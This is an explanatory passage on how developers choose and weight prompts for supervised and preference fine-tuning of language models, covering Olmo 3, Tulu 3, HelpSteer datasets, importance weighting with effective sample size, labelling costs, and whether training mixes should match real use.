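The developers of *Olmo 3* measured what each source contributes to supervised fine-tuning. They trained an older model on 100,000 mixed examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 more from a single category:

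| Examples added | Average of eight tests | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Checkable conditions (IFEval) | Maths (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 5.8 | 61.7 | 6.6 | 23.2 |
| WildChat | 30.9 | 19.2 | 59.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 |
| Checkable conditions | 30.7 | 5.5 | 74.1 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| Maths | 29.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Coding | 28.7 | 5.8 | 57.3 | 6.9 | 26.8 |

Adding WildChat more than tripled the chat score and barely changed the other scores. Each of the other additions raised the score for its own skill and lowered at least one other score. The answers changed along with the prompts, so the prompts may not account for all of the gains.

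For preference training, the same team started with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts and tried replacing half of it with one category at a time. Using what they learned, they designed nine mixes by hand, and the best of these beat the random sample. They worked within a fixed budget because more data did not always help. Scores on two of the three tests they plotted stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 comparisons. The final mix for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning, was:

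| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable conditions | 41,724 | 16.1% |
| Coding | 41,647 | 16.0% |
| Science | 35,008 | 13.5% |
| WildChat | 30,248 | 11.6% |
| Maths | 27,089 | 10.4% |
| Safety | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 22,303 | 8.6% |
| Research tasks (FLAN) | 16,120 | 6.2% |
| Single prompts extended into conversations | 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Multilingual | 6,523 | 2.5% |
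| Other | 2,589 | 1.0% |

The developers built this model for everyday requests, citing OpenAI's finding that people mostly want advice and information. Yet 40% of its preference prompts are about maths, coding and science. OpenAssistant's volunteers supplied only 493 prompts, or 0.2% of the total.

One reason for the difference is that developers choose mixes by their average score on a set of tests, so their choice depends on which tests they include. The overall score in *Tulu 3* gives equal weight to twelve results, of which only AlpacaEval measures open-ended chat. A mix that gained six points there and lost four on each of the two maths tests would score lower overall, even if most users never asked for maths. Olmo 3's developers partly corrected for this by also trying candidate models by hand and preferring those whose answers they liked.

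*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* describes the reverse mix, adding a small portion of real users' queries to prompts from existing datasets. The researchers also set aside real queries for testing and removed any that overlapped with the training data. Testing is a good use of a small log, since a few hundred real prompts can reveal a mismatch between the training prompts and real traffic, even if they are too few to correct it.

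Legal doubts can rule out a log of user conversations. Tulu 3's developers rejected ShareGPT because the people who shared the conversations had never agreed to let them be used in training. They also rejected HelpSteer2, which takes most of its prompts from ShareGPT, and used WildChat instead.

The largest developers disclose much less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, found that OpenAI explained how it selected the prompts for InstructGPT but not those for GPT-4 and later work. OpenAI's 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the mix used in preference comparisons either. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, so logs had not replaced paid experts there.

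### Sampling logs evenly

A random sample of a log repeats its most common requests. To avoid this in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used software to group similar ShareGPT prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each. They also had a model rate each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5. Because real tasks often contain several requirements, they gave level 5 twice the weight of each of the other levels, so it made up about a third of the sample.

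If 1,000 topics get equal shares, each makes up 0.1% of the dataset. A topic that makes up 5% of the log shrinks to a fiftieth of its original share, and one that makes up 0.01% grows tenfold. The result depends on how the software divides prompts into topics. If it splits cooking into ten topics and law into two, cooking gets five times as many prompts as law.

An even spread of topics can still leave out a format. Nvidia's own prompts for summarising, extraction and questions about a given text filled one such gap, though they made up less than 5% of the dataset (at most about 530 prompts). Multiple-choice questions remained scarce. When Nvidia used HelpSteer2's prompts for reinforcement learning, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3 to 56.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the scarcity caused the drop, but it can't be the whole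 explanation, because DPO training on HelpSteer2's comparisons raised the score to 63.2.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia divided the dataset into four parts and sampled each separately:

| Part | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Sampled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Topic and complexity |
| Science and engineering | 4,918 | WildChat | Topic and complexity |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Programming language |
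| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Human language |

Nvidia chose how much code to include, but within the code and multilingual parts it kept languages roughly in proportion to their use in ShareGPT. Python makes up 38% of the code part, and Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part.

Developers can also remove or limit the kinds of prompts that a log has too many of. Olmo 3's developers sorted WildChat prompts using OpenAI's categories of ChatGPT use, then removed or reduced simple greetings and requests for images. For reinforcement learning, they also limited each role-play character to ten prompts. Before they applied this limit, a sample of 57,819 prompts mentioned a character called Natsuki 1,284 times and one called Monika 1,243 times.

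Varied and difficult prompts help only if the judge can score the answers reliably. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, tried HelpSteer3's prompts for reinforcement learning, but its reward model scored the answers unreliably. The reward rose slowly, and the model being trained got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. *Rufus-Air* used the prompts from Anthropic's crowdworkers instead.

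*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on HelpSteer3's prompts, part of Arena 140K and some synthetic safety prompts. Its judge was a 235-billion-parameter model that compared answers in pairs, while Rufus-Air's reward model had 8 billion parameters. The stronger judge may be why the same prompts were usable for Nemotron-Cascade 2, though the two projects differed in many other ways.

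### Rewriting existing prompts

A model can also add what existing prompts lack. Tulu 3's developers took prompts from an earlier training set and added conditions, such as a required number of paragraphs. The modified prompts account for 24% of the comparisons for the smaller Tulu 3 model. The developers also had GPT-4 search WildChat for requests that already contained conditions, and used 10,792 of those requests.

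The developers made nearly 20,000 comparisons that need no judge by having GPT-4o rewrite requests written for imaginary people. For example, if a prompt asks for a packing list in exactly three paragraphs, GPT-4o loosens that condition and answers the new version. Because that answer breaks the original condition, it becomes the rejected answer to the original prompt.

Olmo 3's developers used models to turn single prompts into conversations. For 5,000 prompts, a model wrote follow-up requests. For another 5,000, it wrote related questions or paraphrases to serve as the user's earlier messages. The two answers in each comparison differ only in the last turn, so a judge doesn't have to weigh a better opening against a worse ending. Training on these conversations gives a model practice with long exchanges, but the invented messages may contain few of the complaints and corrections that real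 users send.

Rewriting prompts can also remove useful vagueness. Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team had GPT-4.1 reword some of its general chat prompts for clarity. Clearer prompts make answers easier to score, but a model trained only on them would get little practice with the vague requests that users send.

### Reweighting the comparisons

A developer can instead leave the prompts alone and use Ge and colleagues' weighting, which gives each comparison the weight

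w(x) = p_use(x) / p_data(x),

where p_use(x) is how often prompts like x occur in use and p_data(x) how often they occur in the dataset. Training then minimises the weighted average of the losses.

A dataset might have 1,000 comparisons, 900 on prompts of kind A and 100 on prompts of kind B, for a product whose users send the two kinds equally often. The weight for A is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and the weight for B is 0.5/0.1, or 5. This gives each kind a total weight of 500, which matches the equal split in user traffic.

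The cost is that 100 comparisons carry half the weight, so a few careless judgements among them do more damage. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted comparisons would give an average with the same amount of random error:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 360.

The weighted dataset is therefore worth about 360 comparisons from actual use. The formula assumes that judgements on both kinds are equally noisy and leaves out anything the model learns about B from A.

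Collecting more of B does much more than collecting more of A. With the weights recalculated each time, these are the results:

| A | B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 364 |
| 900 | 200 | 655 |
| 900 | 347 | 1,002 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 400 |

Adding 100 comparisons from A increases the effective sample size by four, while adding 100 from B increases it by 295. About 250 more comparisons from B would give the dataset an effective sample size of 1,000. If the dataset has no comparisons from B, weighting can't make up for their absence, because there is nothing to weight and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

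More comparisons on the same prompts are a poor substitute for new prompts. Tulu 3's developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 comparisons to 383,000 by pairing more of the answers to each prompt, and average performance hardly changed, but it did improve when they added comparisons with new prompts. A developer short of B should therefore look for new B prompts before buying more judgements on the old ones.

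Weighting also requires a way to define the kinds of prompt. A developer could train a classifier to distinguish logged prompts from authored ones and calculate weights from its estimates. With equal numbers of each, an authored prompt with an estimated 5% probability of being logged gets a weight of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. One with a 50% probability gets a weight of 1, which is 19 times as much. Suh and Chang's classifiers could distinguish Anthropic's crowdworker data from any of the logs at least 95% of the time, so most authored prompts might get almost no weight. Defining the kinds by broad subject gives steadier weights but leaves differences within each subject uncorrected.

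### What the options cost

Reweighting costs almost nothing, while collecting more of B means paying for judgements. As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a human comparison at $2 to $5 and a model's judgement at about a tenth of that. At those prices, the 250 extra comparisons of B would cost $500 to $1,250 with human judges and $50 to $125 with a model.

Model judges can be cheaper still. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's ratings for Tulu 3 cost about $10,000. The ratings covered 271,000 prompts, most with four answers each, so each prompt cost less than four cents. At the guide's prices, one human comparison per prompt would cost about $540,000 to $1.4 million.

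When judging is cheap, writing prompts makes up a larger share of the total cost. SQuAD's crowdworkers earned about 12 cents per question in 2016, which is much less than a human comparison costs now but three times the cost of GPT-4o's ratings for one prompt. An expert who spends hours on a task costs far more than either. This favours logs and model-written prompts wherever a model is a good enough judge.

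For many of its comparisons, the Olmo 3 team treated an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, without using a judge. The main expense is then generating the answers, whatever the source of the prompts. But this method can't capture preferences that the larger model satisfies no better than the smaller one.

### Should the mix match use?

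Weights calculated from use treat every request as equally important. But suppose one message in 1,000 is about a possible overdose, and a bad answer to it does 100 times as much harm as a bad answer to any other message. If the developer weights requests by frequency times harm, the overdose messages get 0.1/(0.1 + 0.999), or about 9% of the weight. Safety also has a large share in open recipes, at about 15% of the preference prompts in Tulu 3 and 10% in Olmo 3 Instruct.

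Current use also contains few requests for things a model can't yet do. A developer building an agent to reconcile invoices needs prompts about invoices before customers trust the agent with that work. Current use also contains few requests from people the product doesn't yet serve well. In the earlier retention example, group B fell from 20% of users to 6.9% in three rounds. A developer who matched the training data to each new log would have cut group B's share every time.

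The opposing view is that the mix should follow how often users make each kind of request. Common requests affect the most people, and every comparison used on a rare request leaves one fewer for common ones. A developer can also measure frequency, while its estimates of harm or future demand are guesses that may reflect its own interests. If the harm in the overdose example were estimated at 10 times the usual amount instead of 100, the share would fall from 9% to 1%. Prompts written for future users may also turn out to be unlike anything those users ask.

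Even a developer who cares only about how often each kind of prompt occurs in use should not collect data in the same proportions, because a model learns more from the first comparisons of a kind than from later ones. When two kinds of prompt, A and B, have nothing in common, the error in Ge and colleagues' theorem depends on t_A/s_A + t_B/s_B, where t is a kind's share in use and s is its share in the data. If use is 90% A and 10% B, a dataset with the same split gives 1 + 1 = 2. A 75/25 split gives 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6, so it needs 20% fewer comparisons to reach the same error.

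That split is the best possible here, because the sum is smallest when each kind's share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share in use, and the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1. The developer can still make the loss reflect actual use by giving A a weight of 1.2 and B a weight of 0.4. If A and B have much in common, comparisons of one also teach the model about the other, and the best split could be different.

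A developer still has to guess how much extra weight an overdose question or a future customer deserves. The result is less sensitive to that guess if the developer sets a minimum number of comparisons for each important kind of prompt, large enough to train and test on, and divides the rest of the budget in proportion to the square root of each kind's use.
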